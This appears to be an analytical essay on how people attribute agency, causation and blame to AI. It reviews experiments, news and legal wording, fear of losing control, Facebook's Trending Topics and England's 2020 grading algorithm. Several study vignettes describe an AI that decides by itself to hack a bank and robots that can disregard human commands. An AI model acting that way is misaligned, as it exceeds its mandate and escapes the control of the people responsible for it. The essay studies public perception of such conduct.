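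Suppose, though, that the police had set the threshold at 60, and the system's log shows that the woman scored 52. The software therefore raised no alert, so the officer stopped her on his own judgement. The police would then be wrong to say that the system identified her, even if the judge believed them.

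## What makes people see the machine as the one acting

We can ask why people treat a machine as an agent without accepting the ascription view. Psychologists have tested two likely causes, the machine's autonomy (how much it decides for itself) and the wording used to describe what it does. For example, "the AI denied the loan" presents the machine as acting, whereas "the bank used AI to deny the loan" does not. The experiments give fairly good evidence that autonomy matters and much weaker evidence that wording does.

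### Triangles, desktop computers and ChatGPT

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Justin Barrett has proposed an evolutionary reason why people see agents where there are none. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, but missing a predator behind the bush can be fatal. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why people see one program as an agent and another as a tool.

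In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers even though they agree that computers have no feelings. In one experiment, people did more work for a computer that had earlier "helped" them. About thirty years later, researchers repeated some of the early experiments and found that people no longer responded to desktop computers in this way, perhaps because they had got used to them. Returning a favour to a computer is also weak evidence that someone thinks it acts, since people talk to their cars too.

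Psychologists who study mind perception usually sort the mental capacities that people attribute to things into two dimensions. Agency covers planning, self-control and communication, while experience covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports ratings from 529 people, who placed ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, though not above adults. On experience, they placed it below everything except robots. So people seem able to believe that a machine thinks without believing that it feels anything.

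### The AI that robbed a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each read a story about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI system, and a hack of hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. They rated from 0 to 100 how much Henry and the AI each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen what happened.

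In the first experiment, 50 people read that Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided to hack the bank. They rated the AI's causal role at 80 and Henry's at 42. In explaining their ratings, 26% of responses mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm. But the AI also acted last, and people tend to pick the cause closest to the harm.

The second experiment varied how much the AI chose, and the third swapped the roles of Henry and the AI. These were the average ratings for causing the losses.

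| Story | Henry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| Henry asks the AI for money, and it decides to hack the bank | 51 | 80 |
| Henry mentions that he wants campaign funds, and the AI sets itself the goal of getting money and decides to hack the bank | 48 | 78 |
| The AI orders Henry to hack the bank, and he does | 84 | 56 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money, and he decides to hack the bank | 93 | 27 |

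When Henry ordered the hack, people rated him as more of a cause than the AI, although the AI did the hacking. When the AI chose the means, they rated the AI as more of a cause than Henry. They also rated the AI's foresight higher when it chose to hack the bank (69) than when it followed Henry's order (52), though the hack was the same. The foresight ratings are better evidence than the causal ones that people attributed agency to the AI, because a shadow can cause a wrongful stop but can't foresee it.

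These judgements fit neither the human-agency view nor the machine-agency view, because people treated the AI as something like an instrument in one story and as the main actor in another. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy explains the difference. In an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, one human ordered a harmful act and another carried it out, and people generally considered the second person the cause. A human can refuse an order, but an AI given one may have seemed unable to refuse, more like Calderonio's car factory.

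But the stories differ in more than the AI's autonomy. Carro and Lagnado called Henry "a malicious user" only in the first version, where he also orders a crime. In the second, he makes a vague and harmless request. His rating fell by 31 points from the first version to the second, while the AI's rose by about 18, so much of the change may reflect his innocence. A version in which Henry tells the AI to steal money by any means would help separate the effects of guilt and autonomy, because he would still be guilty but the AI would choose the means.

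Participants also read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, so they didn't have to judge for themselves whether it had decided anything. People dealing with a real system can judge only from its behaviour and what others say about it. The experiment is therefore more informative about how people assign causes once they accept that an AI made a decision than about what would convince them that it had.

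Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made no significant difference. Perhaps people care only about who chose the crime. But each group had just over 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points. (The reported group sizes add up to 162, probably by mistake, since Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people.) Henry's rating of 48 in the third story is odd, because he had asked for nothing, yet people rated him almost as highly as when he had asked for money. They disagreed a lot about him, with a standard deviation of 34 points, so the average describes few of their ratings well.

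### Swapping the roles

People also judged humans and AIs differently for the same conduct. They rated Henry 84 for carrying out an order to hack the bank, and an AI 62 for doing the same. They rated Henry 51 for making the vague request for money, and the AI 27. A person's free decision to commit a crime apparently shields whoever made the harmless request more than an AI's decision does.

That would make sense if people see humans as more autonomous than even a very capable AI. However, Carro and Lagnado recruited a separate group for the swapped stories, and its members were on average seven years older than the earlier participants. The new group also had to accept that an AI wanted funds for its own political campaign. Anyone who found this silly may have discounted the AI's part in the story.

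### Adding a developer and splitting the machine

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Henry then ordered the hack. People rated Henry's causal role at 86, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 54, though the difference between Henry and the developer was not quite statistically significant. They also thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm, even though Henry had ordered the hack. In the other version, the developer had not tested the system properly, and Henry made his vague request and went grocery shopping. People rated the developer and the AI as about equally causal in that version.

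Adding the developer lowered people's ratings of Henry compared with the second experiment, especially when his request was vague, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. This complicates Willson's suggested contrast between seeing an algorithm's agency as human and seeing it as lying within the technology. Many of these participants seem to have done both, since they saw the AI as a main cause and still thought the developer had contributed heavily. However, they had just read about the developer's failings, which a newspaper reader might never hear of.

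In the fifth experiment, the AI consisted of a language model, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the request was vague, people rated the tool 78, the language model 69 and Henry 25. When the AI was a single system, they rated Henry 51 for the same request. Participants could rate everyone highly, so a high rating for the AI did not require a low one for Henry. A company that presents its product as a team of cooperating agents might therefore make the customer seem less involved, even unintentionally.

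This result fits poorly with the explanation from autonomy. People rated the tool higher than the language model, even though the model worked out the steps. Coming last in the chain may have mattered more to them than choosing the method. But participants had read that the tool acted autonomously too, so the story didn't clearly separate a planner from an instrument.

All five experiments used the same fictional crime, and none of the stories resembles the police camera in the shopping street. The police chose both the goal and the means, as Henry did when he ordered the hack, so the results suggest people would see the police as the main cause. But Henry wanted the bank's money, whereas nobody wanted the camera to flag the wrong woman. That difference could matter a great deal, because the ratings closely followed intention.

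### Whether the wording matters

In an experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, people read about a Mrs Smith who reaches for a napkin and sets a tablecloth on fire. Some read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team replicated the finding in 2022. Writers can similarly make a machine seem to be the one acting by making it the subject of an active verb.

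Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether describing an AI as an agent affects how people judge it. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version presented the AI as an agent and the other as an instrument that the company used. Petersen and Almor excluded 35 people who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story. The remaining 122 rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

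On average, the students rated the company's responsibility at 70, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 43. But they disagreed sharply about the AI: 16 put it at the bottom of the scale, 12 gave it 50 and 11 gave it 100. Some evidently thought that a program can't be responsible for anything, and others that it can be fully responsible.

The average ratings did not differ between the two wordings. Because the ratings were so unevenly spread, Petersen and Almor used regression models that also included students' self-reported experience with AI. In these models, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text presented it as an agent, but those with more experience did not (p = 0.032 for the interaction). This fits a theory that people treat a machine as an agent when they have no better way to predict it. The agent wording also made students hold the company less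 responsible, especially those with more experience. Petersen and Almor suggest that these more experienced students accepted the causal story but refused to treat a program as responsible, so they assigned less responsibility to the company without assigning more to the AI.

That may be right, but a study of 122 students is weak evidence for it. The median student rated their own experience at 10 out of 100, so "more experienced" means something like having used a chatbot now and then. Only 42 students were above the average of about 20. Petersen and Almor also chose among several models after seeing the data, and they had wrongly predicted that the wording would affect inexperienced people's judgments of the company more. The study gives a reason to run a larger experiment on experience and wording, but it can't support the general claim that agentive language makes people excuse companies.

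Later work has had mixed results. Petersen's dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), which added eye-tracking, reports that agentive wording led people to see AIs as more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. The wording also made it easier for readers to process sentences in which an AI is the subject of a verb that normally takes a living subject. Petersen describes the risk as greatest for readers who already tend to see things as human, whereas in the earlier study a questionnaire about that tendency did not help predict ratings. Stone, by contrast, gave people news stories with either human or computational metaphors and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to language models.

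The largest of these experiments also suggests a small effect or none. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two wordings. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered other questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI.

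Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Their result can therefore count as evidence that wording has no effect, not just as a failure to find one. The evidence from both technologies combined favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes. The evidence for language models alone was less clear, and the results on the AI's responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive.

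A further 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. After a single reading session, they were much more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing. They also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. If that result holds up, frightening content may do more than human-like verbs to make people talk about a machine as though it had a mind.

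The experiments by Petersen and Almor and by Hou and colleagues don't contradict each other. The students in South Carolina read two wordings of the incident they had to judge, while Hou and colleagues' participants read general articles and then judged unrelated incidents. A verb in an accident report could affect how readers judge that accident, even if the same verb in a general article has no effect on later judgments. These studies also didn't test the effect of reading such language every day for years, as people who follow the news do.

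Wording and facts are also harder to separate than these designs suggest. Carro and Lagnado found large differences with phrases such as "took the initiative". A reader who has no other information learns a fact from that phrase, that nobody told the AI to hack the bank, even though an editor might call it only a choice of wording.

### How news, companies and laws describe AI

Writers also use active verbs for things that few people would mistake for agents. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research on AI in universities, gives the example "policy requires disclosure", which leaves out the staff who wrote and approved the policy.

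How often AI is presented as acting depends on what one counts. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) started with 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of the 1,631 that focused on language models, 742 (45%) presented the technology as an agent, but only 144 (9%) described it as having a mind. Some of those 144 were hostile, since calling chatbots "bullshitters" is also a human metaphor. Few sentences explicitly denied that the models were agents.

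*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) used a broad measure and found some human-like description of AI in 88% of news articles and 74% of research abstracts from a leading computational linguistics conference. Mackiewicz's team at Iowa State University used a narrower measure, searching a database of more than 20 billion words of news for verbs such as "learns", "understands" and "needs". Mackiewicz told News From The States that these verbs appear with AI terms less often than earlier commentary suggests. Each use also has to be checked in context, because saying that AI needs electricity doesn't imply that it has a mind, any more than saying that a car needs petrol does.

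Of the verbs applied to AI, "say" has probably changed most in use. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common after the chatbot's release. The change reflects the technology as well as style, because chatbots produce sentences that a journalist can quote and earlier systems mostly did not.

Quoting a chatbot can mislead readers about who made a statement. NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts", but *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* reports that xAI, the company that operates Grok, had posted the statement. On another occasion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI*, news outlets treated an apology from Grok as an official response, although a user had asked the chatbot to write a "heartfelt apology".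 Given what Hou and colleagues found, omitting the company's or user's role probably does more harm than using a human-like verb.

Companies also make the machine the subject of sentences in their announcements. In examples that Petersen and Almor collected, Google wrote that Gemini can "understand, explain and generate high-quality code", and Microsoft that Copilot "promises to unlock productivity for everyone". OpenAI warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". A company that wanted only to exaggerate its product's abilities would be unlikely to write that warning. Making the machine the subject is also the shortest way to put the point.

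In law, such shortcuts can have consequences regardless of how readers feel about them. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to legislative texts in which tools "make" consequential decisions, because this wording blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it. It recommends using verbs such as "detect", "score" and "rank" for systems, and reserving "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. A rule should state that a named contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm from a named developer at a defined threshold, not that AI verifies identity. Brookings gives examples of the problem but doesn't count how many laws have it.

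For the police camera, this is good advice on any of the four views of agency. "The software scored her above the threshold that the police had set, and an officer stopped her" gives a court more useful information than "the system identified her". The recommended verbs, such as "score" and "rank", fit an AI agent less well, because they do not describe a program that finds a train cancelled, looks for a coach and pays for the ticket. A legislator who refuses to write that the program chose the coach will need another verb, because neither the customer nor the developer chose it.

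## Whether seeing the machine as an agent makes people fear losing control

People can believe that a program decided to hack a bank and still not fear it. Carro and Lagnado asked participants about causes, blame and foresight, but not about fear. Hou and colleagues asked whether humans might lose control of AI, but could not tell whether human-like wording affected the answers.

Willson's suggestion about agency and control therefore needs other evidence. Several experiments have found that people feel somewhat more threatened by a machine they believe to be autonomous. Others have found that people are more inclined to see a mind in a thing they cannot predict or control. If both are right, a survey could show that frightened people see more agency in machines, but not whether the fear or the perception of agency came first.

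### Two older fears

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political scientist Winner (1977) described out-of-control technology as a persistent theme of modern thought. He replaces "Who governs?" with "What governs?" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, 2018). An advanced technological society may have requirements that determine how it operates, whoever holds office. For example, a city that depends on a power grid has to keep the grid running, even if its mayor was elected on a promise to fight the electricity company.

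The grid in this example has no goals, yet it limits what the mayor can do. People can therefore fear that technology is out of control without thinking that any machine is an agent.

In *Empire of Conspiracy*, Melley describes a different fear. "Agency panic", as Melley calls it, is an intense fear that powerful outside forces can shape or control individuals. Melley uses it to explain why stories about thought control, surveillance and corporate plots became so prominent in American culture after the Second World War. Melley also thinks that these stories reassert a comforting idea of the self. This makes sense because anyone who fears that something has taken over their mind assumes that it was their own to begin with.

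Winner asks whether people can steer technology, while the panic Melley describes is about whether something is controlling them. A traveller may worry that she can't stop an AI agent that has started buying train tickets. She may also worry that her news feed is changing how she votes, but she can suspect the company that runs the feed and still regard the software as a mere tool. Willson's suggestion could be true of one of these worries and false of the other.

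In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. An airline passenger has no direct control over the plane and may still be right to feel safe. They see the difficulty as working out how much people can sustainably delegate.

### Robots that could ignore commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. This group also had more negative attitudes towards robots and was more opposed to robotics research. Perceived threats to jobs, resources and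 safety often explained more of this opposition than perceived threats to identity did.

This is weaker support for Willson than it looks, because the description combined acting independently with being able to disregard commands. People may be unable to stop a robot that can disregard commands, so viewers who felt threatened may have been reacting to the loss of control itself. A guide dog also acts on its own initiative, and can even refuse an order to cross a road, but few people find it threatening. To show that agency is frightening in itself, the researchers would have needed robots that chose their own actions but always stopped when told to.

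In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) found a weaker reaction among 163 German university students who read about a robot called VIVA with either high or low autonomy. Greater autonomy did not change how many conflicting thoughts and feelings the students reported about the robot, but it made them feel more torn. That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the students' commitment to technology. The students associated the robot with help and companionship as well as social isolation and privacy risks, so "fear" would be a poor summary of their attitude.

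### An assistant that switches itself on

The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments with 2,702 American adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented an office assistant called Corion, which does calculations and searches for information. They wanted to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, because stories about AI usually combine them.

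In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, then abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stays off until someone turns it on. The sentient Corion enjoys the breeze and stays content long afterwards, while the non-sentient one feels nothing. Participants then rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. Three of these questions measured perceived harm on a scale from 1 to 7, such as whether robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations.

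The descriptions strongly affected how autonomous people thought Corion was. In the first experiment, people rated its autonomy at an average of 12 out of 100 in the non-autonomous version and 75 in the autonomous one. But perceived harm was only about half a point higher on the seven-point scale.

The table shows the effects on perceived harm in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions of the published test statistics, and their sentience figures show only the size of the difference, not its direction.

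| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.02, not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.06, not significant |

An effect of 0.28 is small. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who read about the autonomous Corion would have about a 58% chance of seeing more harm in AI than a random person who read about the other Corion. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. In the largest experiment, the chance was about 53%.

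Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did. The third experiment supports this fairly well. In the fourth, the gap between 0.11 and 0.06 could be due to chance, and the first two experiments give no reason to think autonomy matters more. A safer conclusion is that autonomy raised perceived harm a little every time they tested it, while sentience did so only once.

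Sentience may have seemed threatening in the second experiment because people took it as a sign of autonomy. Nobody had told them whether Corion was autonomous, and those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. In the later experiments, the researchers also told everyone whether Corion was autonomous, and the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. The results also fit another explanation that Pauketat and colleagues mention, which is that they ran the third experiment after the release of ChatGPT, when people were reading different news about AI.

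The autonomous Corion also made people more considerate of AIs. In the first experiment, it increased agreement with statements such as that AIs deserve respect by 0.44 standard deviations, more than it increased perceived harm. In the fourth, the effect on such statements was again larger, at about twice the effect on harm. So people who see a machine as an agent may become more concerned for it as well as more afraid of it.

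The story may have encouraged this sympathy. After the description, every participant read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. An assistant that can choose its own goals but still works overtime when told to isn't much of a threat to human control. A story in which Corion refused might have frightened people more, although it would have mixed autonomy with disobedience, as Złotowski and colleagues did.

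### Support for bans

Describing Corion as autonomous did not significantly change support for bans on advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested this. The experiments were poorly suited to detecting political consequences of the fear, so these results do not show that it has none.

People who saw more harm in AI did tend to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If the small extra fear that Corion caused led to support for bans at the same rate, support in the first experiment should have risen by about 0.14 of a standard deviation (0.28 × 0.51). The actual difference was 0.12, close to the expected rise but too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. In the fourth experiment, the expected rise was about 0.06 and the actual difference was almost exactly zero, but even 1,451 people are too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.06.

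The questionnaire also included a question about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant that starts work without permission. Someone alarmed by Corion might want a law requiring an off switch, but she could not say so in her answers.

Złotowski and colleagues, by contrast, found that autonomous robots increased opposition to robotics research. This may be because a video of a robot that can ignore commands is more alarming than a page of text about Corion, or because people find it easier to oppose research on robots than to support a worldwide ban.

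### Measuring fear of losing control

None of these questions about harm directly measures the fear of losing control. A person may expect AI to harm future generations by replacing workers, yet think companies will control it perfectly. Another may think that nobody can control a recommendation system, but that it does no harm.

Public surveys can have the same limitation. Pauketat and colleagues cite a representative 2021 survey of American adults in which 51% thought that AI might harm them personally, 69% that it might harm people in the United States and 65% that it might harm future generations. These fears had grown by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Worry was widespread before AI agents became common products, but the figures don't show whether people feared machines with their own goals, careless companies or something else.

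To measure the fear Willson describes, a survey would have to ask separately how much control people think they have over AI in their lives and how much they want. The gap between the two answers would be more informative than either alone. For example, most people probably have very little control over how their spam filter works and don't want more. The survey would also have to specify the kind of control, since being able to refuse a chatbot at work is different from being able to predict what it will write.

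Wang and Wang's AI anxiety scale, a questionnaire that divides the fear of AI into several factors, has one factor named after sociotechnical blindness, the mistake of overlooking the humans around a program. Johnson and Verdicchio thought this mistake was one of the causes of fear of AI. But a scale of how afraid people are can't show whether they have made it. An engineer who knows that her employer skipped its safety tests may be very afraid that the product will get out of control without overlooking anyone. Someone who believes that the product runs itself does overlook the humans around it, but may be delighted rather than afraid.

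To detect the blindness, researchers could describe an AI failure and ask people to list everyone who could have prevented it. If those who listed only the machine were also the most afraid, that would be evidence for Johnson and Verdicchio's explanation, but a high anxiety score alone would not.

### When the lack of control comes first

So far, this section has treated perceived agency as a possible cause of fear. A well-known theory in psychology suggests that a lack of control can itself lead people to perceive agency. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people are more likely to anthropomorphise, or attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things, when ideas about humans come readily to mind, when they want company, and when they want to explain and understand how something behaves. The last factor, which psychologists call "effectance motivation",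 includes the wish to predict and control one's surroundings.

Epley gives an everyday example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. When a car starts, the driver has no reason to think about its mind, but when it doesn't start, the driver attributes a mind to it and gets angry at it.

*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) describes how Waytz and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2010. In one study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computers had minds. In three others, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to those that behaved predictably. The unpredictable ones also produced more activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other minds.

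These results have a simpler explanation than a wish for control, but another experiment helps to rule it out. If a robot turns left when everyone expects it to turn right, that is some evidence that it is deciding for itself, so people may just be drawing a reasonable conclusion. In the other experiment, all participants watched videos of a robot, but only some were paid for predicting what it would do, and the paid participants anthropomorphised it more. Both groups had the same evidence about the robot, so the payment must have caused the difference. It might have made people watch more closely, but that is still an effect of wanting to predict the robot.

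Waytz also describes an older experiment by Barrett and Johnson with marbles that an electromagnet could move. People who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people who didn't operate it did so significantly more often. The operators also knew why the marbles were moving, so either their control or their knowledge could explain the difference. Another group that watched somebody else operate the magnet would have helped separate the two, because it would have had the knowledge without the control.

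Most of this research concerns minds in general, which include feelings as well as plans. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, looked at agency separately. They asked 224 Americans to imagine working for the government and to divide $100 million between task forces that would study either an enemy country's plans and purposes or its emotions and feelings. Some had to predict what the country would do, and others had to form a friendly connection with it. The first group allocated $66 million to studying plans and purposes, and the second allocated $60 million.

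So the wish to predict seems to direct attention towards agency in particular, but only slightly. This result may not apply to a thermostat, because countries have governments that actually make plans, and the participants were choosing what to investigate rather than judging whether the country had a mind.

The theory has had at least one setback. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated an earlier study by Epley and others and could not confirm that lonelier people anthropomorphise more. Their result concerns the wish for company, so it doesn't refute the claim about control. But it is a reason to repeat the 2010 experiments, preferably with AI agents, which are more capable than anything the original participants could have seen.

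### A mind can make a machine less frightening

If people attribute minds to things to understand them, doing so might make people feel more in control. Waytz and colleagues tested this with short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. Participants wrote about two of them as if they were human and about the other two objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised.

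This is close to the opposite of what Willson suggests. On this theory, someone confused by a program feels uneasy, begins to think it wants something, and then feels less uneasy because its behaviour now makes sense. Waytz also mentions an experiment in which people who expected to meet an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more, and were more accepting of it, than people who expected a predictable one.

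Such an effect would be easy to miss in a survey. Suppose confusing software makes people both more afraid and more inclined to see it as an agent. Suppose also that seeing it as an agent then reduces the fear a little. The most frightened people would still tend to be those who saw the most agency, because the confusion caused both. A reader might conclude from the survey that companies should stop describing software as an agent, but doing so would make users slightly more afraid.

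The two lines of research also study different parts of control. Waytz and colleagues measured whether people felt they could predict what something would do, while Złotowski and colleagues described robots that people might not be able to command. Someone who believes that an AI agent wants to finish booking her trip may feel sure what it will do next, and that certainty may make her more afraid if she can't stop it. Seeing a machine as an agent could therefore reduce one part of the fear and increase another.

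### An experiment to separate cause from effect

To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary agency and control independently. They could ask volunteers to use a program that books imaginary trips and behaves the same way for everyone. Half would read that it pursues the goal of getting them to their destination, and the other half that it calculates each step with a fixed formula. Both descriptions could be true of a program built on a language model. Within each half, some volunteers would have a working stop button and others none. Everyone would then rate how much the program acted on its own goals and how worried they were that they could not control it.

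| Explanation | Effect of describing the program as an agent | Effect of removing the stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an agent causes the fear | More fear, even with a stop button | Perhaps more fear, but no change in how much agency people see |
| Lack of control makes people see an agent | No change in fear | More fear, and people see more agency |
| Seeing an agent gives people a sense of mastery | Less fear, mainly without a stop button | More fear, and people see more agency |

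More than one explanation could be partly right, so the size of each effect would matter. The researchers would also have to check what volunteers inferred from the descriptions. Just as participants took Corion's feelings as a sign of autonomy, volunteers might assume that a program with goals would ignore the stop button. Letting them press the button once at the start would mostly prevent this.

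If the description changed fear by only 0.11 of a standard deviation, as in the biggest Corion experiment, the experiment would need about 2,600 volunteers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Removing the stop button would probably have a larger effect, because it takes away control instead of changing how people think about the program.

A single session would still miss changes that build up over months. An employee might start to see her software as an agent after an update lets it act without asking for approval, and that view might make her more anxious about later updates. To observe both changes, researchers would have to question the same employees several times, starting before the first update.

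## Fear of the people behind the algorithm

Willson's suggestion about agency and control also applies to people who think an algorithm's agency is human. Someone who believes that people control an algorithm has little reason to fear that it will escape their control, but may fear what those people use it for. In 2016, many American conservatives had this fear about a list of news topics on Facebook.

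### Facebook's Trending Topics

The list, called Trending Topics, appeared next to users' news feeds. Software detected subjects that many users were discussing, and a small team of contractors, known as curators, chose among them and wrote short descriptions. Most users probably assumed that software did all of this.

On 9 May 2016, the technology site Gizmodo published accusations from former curators. According to Fortune's *Facebook ‘Trending’ Topics Bias Report Sparks Social Media Fury* (2016), one curator said that workers had routinely suppressed stories of interest to conservative readers and "artificially" added others to the list. Republican Senator John Thune then wrote to Facebook demanding an explanation by 24 May.

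Facebook investigated itself and responded a day before its deadline. It said its curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at nearly identical rates and that it could not substantiate any politically motivated suppression (Fortune, *Facebook says no evidence of political bias in trending topics*, 2016). Equal rates are weak evidence of fairness, because fair curators might have approved more conservative topics if those had been more popular that spring. The rates also don't show whether curators added topics that few users were discussing.

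But the accusation was weak evidence too, since it came from a few anonymous former workers. LSE's *Facebook may be biased against conservative stories* (2016) suggested that the curators might be unintentionally biased, and that conservatives might see a liberal slant in Facebook even if it had none.

Many critics also objected that Facebook had hidden the curators. Carrigan's *Social ontology matters for how we attribute causality* quotes Bucher, who describes a prevailing sense that Facebook should not claim to use algorithms to make decisions when people make them. Newspaper readers know that editors have political opinions and can allow for them. Facebook's users could not do this because they did not know about the curators.

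In late August, Facebook dismissed the curators and left the choice of topics mostly to software, with engineers checking the results. Within days, the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook removed the story and apologised. Critics had complained in May about editors interfering with the software, but now there was reason to complain that no editor had corrected it. Facebook closed Trending Topics in 2018.

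Removing the curators therefore moved the complaint from people to software, although people still ran the list. Managers had decided to do without editors, and engineers had decided what the software would count as a trend. Critics had suspected the curators of political motives. The new complaint concerned a different fault, the software's inability to recognise a false story, which removing the curators did nothing to fix.

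### The exam grades of 2020

In Britain four years later, the complaint moved in the other direction. The government closed schools in March 2020 because of the pandemic and cancelled the summer's exams. Teachers in England submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of their students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to calculate the final grades.

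For most students, the model used the ranking but not the teacher's grade. As a simplified example, suppose a school has 20 maths students and a tenth of its students usually get an A. If its teachers recommend five students for an A this year, the model gives an A to the top two in the ranking and lower grades to the other three. The real model also used students' results in earlier exams, but a brilliant student at a school with poor past results could still get a lower grade than she deserved.

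Very small groups were an exception, because the model had too few students and used the teachers' grades instead. Private schools benefited because they had such small groups more often. This could happen without anyone intending to help them.

The aim came from the education secretary, Gavin Williamson. In the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, sent to the head of Ofqual on 31 March, he asked for grades to follow, as far as possible, a similar distribution to previous years. Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would take the direction into account and consult the public on how to standardise the grades. Ofqual chose the method, and the exam boards carried out the calculation.

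*Exam Results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020), a Cabinet Office note to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, lists the warnings officials received. By May, Ofqual had discussed the problem of strong students in weak schools, but it concluded that it could not correct this without being unfair to others. Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, complained in June that the model ignored the teachers' grades. On 31 July, Tim Oates of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment warned that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students. Officials decided to deal with such cases through appeals.

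Students received their A-level results on 13 August, the day Ofqual first published a technical note on the model. Some protested outside the Department for Education in London, chanting "Fuck the algorithm", because they wanted the government to use their teachers' grades. The chant blamed the software, but the students had gone to the ministry to get the decision changed, so they evidently didn't think the software was in charge.

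The government gave in on 17 August and returned grading to teachers. The model had been introduced because teachers were expected to grade generously.

Williamson had asked for a grade distribution like that of earlier years, and the model lowered many teachers' grades to produce one. On results day, the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* still described the standardised grades as "in line with my Direction". Two weeks later, on 26 August, Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as quoted in PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020). The word "mutant" suggests that nobody had given such a direction and that the program had turned into something its makers did not intend.

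"Mutant" is a slightly better description of some individual results. MacNamara mentions a report of a student who got an A in further maths and a D in maths, which is usually the easier course. Presumably nobody wanted that, but it doesn't require a program that has changed. A fixed rule can also produce absurd results in cases its authors didn't consider.

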